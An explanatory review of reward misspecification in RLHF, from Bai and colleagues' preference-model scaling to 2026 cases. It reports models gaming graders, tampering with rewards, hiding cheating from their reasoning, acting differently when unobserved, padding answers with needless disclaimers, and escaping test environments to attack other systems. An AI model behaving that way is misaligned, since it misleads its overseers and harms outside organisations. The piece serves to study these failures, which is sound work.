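*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chat models, which the company refreshed with conversations from Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences because they found users' behaviour too noisy. They also filtered the comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis, to keep the preference model from simply learning to reward those.

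Seven of the eight models that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The process clearly raises engagement, as Nie and colleagues intended, but engagement needn't match what is good for users. Pan and colleagues' imaginary video site had the same problem when it counted hours watched. A one-week trial would also probably miss the slower effects that OpenAI said it had overlooked.

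Whether a bias keeps growing over many rounds is less certain. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes a plausible way this could happen. Users may favour a trait such as sycophancy or warmth, and developers then train the next model on those choices. Users' tastes may also drift towards what the models already do. The growth could stop if people come to dislike the trait in its extreme form.

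*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a simulation in which the preference data favoured a bias from the start and GPT-4.1 ranked the new responses in each round. The share of biased responses rose rapidly towards 100% in the early rounds, until nearly every new pair contained two biased responses. Pairs in which only the preferred response was biased then made up a smaller share of the data. The share of biased responses fell in later rounds because the new comparisons had mostly stopped rewarding the bias, without GPT-4.1 having to reject it. The policies also lost some of their improvement in quality.

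## What larger models improved and what they left

Developers can improve a preference model (PM) by collecting fresh comparisons or by making the model larger. Bai and colleagues trained PMs and policies at seven sizes, the largest with 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and asked whether developers should spend money on more data or bigger models.

### Accuracy, model size and data

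For PMs trained only on helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula to accuracy on held-out pairs:

$$\text{accuracy in \%} \approx 72 + 0.7\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}} + 1.5\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. A PM with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore get 72% of pairs right. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but it uses natural logarithms elsewhere, as when it gives log 64 as about 4.2. If the logarithm here is also natural, ten times the parameters adds about 1.6 percentage points and ten times the data adds about 3.5. Going from 13 million parameters to 52 billion, the full range in the study, adds about 5.8 points.

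Whatever the base of the logarithm, multiplying the parameters by ten raises accuracy about as much as multiplying the comparisons by three. Accuracy rises slowly either way. With 1.4 million comparisons, as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, the 100-billion-parameter preference model would reach 76%, and reaching 80% would take about 17 million.

Those last figures are unreliable as forecasts. The formula eventually predicts accuracy above 100%, so it must fail at some point, probably much earlier because workers are inconsistent. If they chose at random in two comparisons out of five, no model could match more than 80% of their choices. The researchers also took a shortcut with the data term. Each PM saw each comparison only once, so they estimated the effect of more data from the accuracy curve of a single training run instead of training separate models on datasets of different sizes.

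The pattern didn't hold for other data either. On comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project, accuracy changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. A formula fitted to the smaller models would not have predicted the jump. Bai and colleagues wondered if it happened because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

### Learning two rules that conflict

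Larger PMs had a clearer advantage when the training data rewarded conflicting behavior. The researchers trained each PM on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data in steps of 10%. PMs trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other.

A result far below 50% means that the PM had learned a rule that the other dataset reverses, whereas a result near 50% would have meant that training on one dataset taught it nothing relevant to the other. Suppose someone asks how to break into a car, and one response explains while the other declines. A PM trained only on helpfulness data will tend to prefer the explanation, which is labeled as worse in the red-teaming data. A PM trained only on red-teaming data will tend to wrongly prefer responses that do less when the request is ordinary.

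PMs of every size could learn from a mixture, but the small ones needed the proportions to be about right. The large ones did nearly as well across a wide range of mixtures. In a related experiment, the researchers kept all the data and changed how much the red-teaming comparisons counted in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

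Each $\mathcal{L}$ is the average penalty for wrong predictions on one kind of data. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points for the 13-million-parameter PM, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter PM. Average accuracy across the two kinds of data was higher when $\lambda$ was 2 or 3 than when it was 1, which makes sense because the static dataset had about 2.2 times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-teaming ones.

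Bai and colleagues suggested that a preference model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching rule, and that larger models are better at the first step. Another of their experiments fits this idea. They tried to detect red-teaming prompts without using any examples of them, by measuring how far a prompt's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads) lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. With the best layer of the 52-billion-parameter model, a random red-teaming prompt lay farther away than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Smaller models did worse. But when the researchers trained a simple detector with just ten red-teaming prompts, the largest model reached 94%, and the smallest, with 13 million parameters, reached 86%, about the same as the largest had reached without examples.

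These experiments are good evidence that increasing model size reduces learning error, the part of misspecification that comes from mispredicting people's choices. They didn't test whether those choices were right. If the red-teaming labels favour a flat refusal over a thoughtful one, a larger preference model will learn to favour it too, and will probably be better at recognising when to do so.

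### What RLHF did to policies of different sizes

Many researchers at the time worried about an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to behave well would make it less capable. Bai and colleagues tested this on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. RLHF made the small policies worse. The policies with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on all but a trivia test when the prompt contained no worked examples. With worked examples in the prompt, they did about as well as before.

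Coding followed the same pattern, even though the human feedback contained hardly any code. The researchers applied the usual RLHF to models with extra training on Python, then had them complete short functions. RLHF improved the performance of large models but worsened that of small ones. The gain was modest, and prompting the original model with a couple of coding examples helped slightly more. When the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF didn't help, although the researchers had thought that a fully aligned model would still try to write correct code.

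The small policies' losses may not be due to size alone, because nearly all the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models. Still, Bai and colleagues warned that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. That warning also applies to much of the evidence for over-optimisation, since Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and Wolf and colleagues' had at most 160 million.

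These results don't measure how accurate the reward is, because a large policy can do better on a trivia test and still write answers that the preference model overrates.

### Why misspecification might persist

The study's results support an argument that larger models won't eliminate misspecified rewards, although Bai and colleagues never set it out in one place. The argument starts from the premise that the preference model is imperfect, which few would dispute. The confident mistake about US elections supports this premise better than the preference model's wrong answers on held-out comparisons, which are weak evidence because many may come from noise in the labels.

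The argument also holds only if training exploits these imperfections. OpenAI's gold-model experiments are better evidence of this than the split-data experiment, whose results could be due to ordinary noise.

Larger PMs have fewer exploitable errors but still have some, a pattern Gao and colleagues saw at every size they tried. Of the argument's premises, this one depends most on extrapolation, because a trend among models of up to 3 billion parameters may not hold at a hundred times that size. Policies also grow, and if a larger policy found errors faster than a larger PM lost them, the problem would get worse with scale. Gao and colleagues found little sign of this with two policy sizes, but some of Pan and colleagues' simulated policies began to exploit a flawed reward only once they were large enough.

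The last premise is that human choices limit what any PM can learn. Bai and colleagues warned that when workers miss subtle errors, a model's incentives "may no longer be aligned". This premise could support the conclusion without the premise about size, because a larger PM would only learn the workers' mistakes more accurately. More capable policies should also make subtler errors, so this limit could matter more as models improve.

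The argument can still fail if the reward stops depending on unaided human judgement. Bai and colleagues pointed out that "a great many sources of truth are not based on human judgment", and hoped that methods independent of human feedback could make models honest. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that some misranking will remain. That misranking may be too small to matter, or training may stop before a policy exploits it.

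### The researchers' optimism and their doubts

Bai and colleagues were fairly optimistic. Training against the preference model stayed reliable for a long stretch, workers clearly preferred the trained models, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less as preference models grew. The researchers thought their techniques were a reasonable way to make models helpful and harmless at the capability levels of the time. They described aligned behaviour as "just another capability", which large models could learn alongside everything else.

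This is a sensible reading of their data, since a reward doesn't have to be perfect to improve a model, and the 2022 policies were much better assistants than the models they started from. But the qualification "at present capability levels" is important, and the researchers listed concerns about what might happen beyond those levels.

One limitation was that Bai and colleagues had only studied average behaviour. If a policy does something terrible once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has less than a 10% chance of containing an example, and the average score will look fine even if it does. They said the next step would be to find and eliminate bad behaviour in the worst case. They also suggested reshaping the reward to punish bad responses more than it rewards good ones.

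The researchers also worried that training had aligned the models only "on the surface". After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but that doesn't show that the differences between groups had shrunk. Another test measured how strongly the models associated 76 occupations with men or women. The trained model showed much the same pattern of associations as the model it started from, and its overall bias score was higher.

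### Learned scores in recent models

Models have since become far more capable, so they are a harder test of both the optimism and the doubts. OpenAI trained a 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, and the model flattered users. This shows that a reward based on people's approval could still cause problems in a leading product.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of all responses. OpenAI had trained that personality with a separate reward. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

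Nobody meant to reward mentions of goblins. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the score, but a model probably did it, since a simple program probably couldn't judge whether a reply is playful and nerdy. During training, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI had reused some model outputs as example answers, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor because its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

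The goblins did little harm, and OpenAI could find them because the words are easy to count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident advice would not produce such easily counted words.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model for a similar reason. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks. The reassuring stock phrases of the *Constitutional AI* policies, described in December 2022, were much the same fault, so three years of larger models had not removed it, although Anthropic's monitoring caught the 2026 case within days.

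### Rewards that a program checks

Much of the recent evidence concerns a different kind of reward, which developers often use for coding and mathematics, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that user ratings are an incomplete measure of helpful conversation, just as passing tests is an incomplete measure of working code.

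Code tests and preference models (PMs) fail in different ways. A code test doesn't predict anyone's preferences, so it has no learning error for a larger PM to reduce, and it can't be biased by flattering workers. It fails when a program can pass without handling the cases it leaves unchecked. If a test checks a sorting program on only three lists, a program that just stores the three sorted lists will get full reward every time. Fixing this requires a better test, and a larger reward model wouldn't help.

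METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers behaved this way, exploiting bugs in its scoring code or tampering with a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed an understanding that users wouldn't want this behaviour. A lack of understanding therefore can't explain it, and a more capable model won't necessarily stop just because it understands its instructions better.

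Developers have found many such gaps in their own training. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules its models train on. It flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Its automated monitors sometimes flagged real problems that human reviewers dismissed as false alarms.

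This evidence supports the 2022 argument in part, by confirming that training teaches even the largest models to exploit whatever earns reward, with no preference model involved. But it can't show whether larger preference models would make fewer errors, and the limits of human judgement affect the results only through the people who write and review the tests.

### From cheating on tasks to wider misbehaviour

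In 2022, the main worry about an exploited reward was that responses would be worse than their scores suggested. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, raised a more serious concern by finding that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The researchers had told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then trained them on coding environments from Anthropic's production work.

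Other researchers couldn't check this directly because Anthropic's models and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They built programming tasks with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and included an instruction not to use them, all four models still learned to use them in most runs. When the models' only information about the loopholes came from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

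The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but its average rate across all the tests was 12.8%. Most of the other models that had learned to cheat had lower averages. In a third set-up, which combined the prompt with the documents, the largest model misbehaved less after learning to cheat. Reading the documents alone also made some models more prone to misbehave, which Anthropic hadn't seen in its own study.

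Golechha and colleagues also noticed that with a stronger KL penalty, models more often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. That would make cheating harder to detect, although the researchers studied this effect closely in only a few runs.

In a larger test in 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 of its own environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

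The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that the hackable environments caused the change. It doesn't show how much hacking an ordinary training run can contain before the same change occurs, because Anthropic picked these environments for their flaws. The public models' better results support a version of the optimistic reading from 2022, but the improvement didn't come from scale alone, since Anthropic credits it largely to finding and fixing bad environments.

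### Models that follow the grader

A reward can also teach a model to consider how it is graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and it may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. A model that reward hacks may cheat out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards.

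To measure this, the researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents said the reverse. The researchers then compared how often each copy used the style:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader likes } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{leadership likes } f)$$

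If the copies used the style 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. The contrast is needed because a model might pick up any style it has just read a lot about. The gap was 86 points in an open model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards and 33 in the unmodified version, so the measure seems to track something real.

In versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, the gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty with a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Late in training, whether the model kept the promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. These versions came from a single run and had no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently.

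The average-case tests that worried Bai and colleagues are especially weak against a model like this, which may pass an honesty test because it has inferred that the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could behave differently when nobody is grading. The 2022 argument attributed the problem to the reward, but here a flawless reward could still produce an untrustworthy policy.

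During cybersecurity exercises in 2026 that were supposed to be offline, several Claude models reached the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It suspects that flawed training environments contributed, but it found no single cause, and the biased reasoning it saw in the worst incident did not become more common during training. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the limits of testing than about rewards.

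When Anthropic recreated the worst incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Anthropic also reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Its models differ in their training environments as well as in capability, so these results can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of better training.
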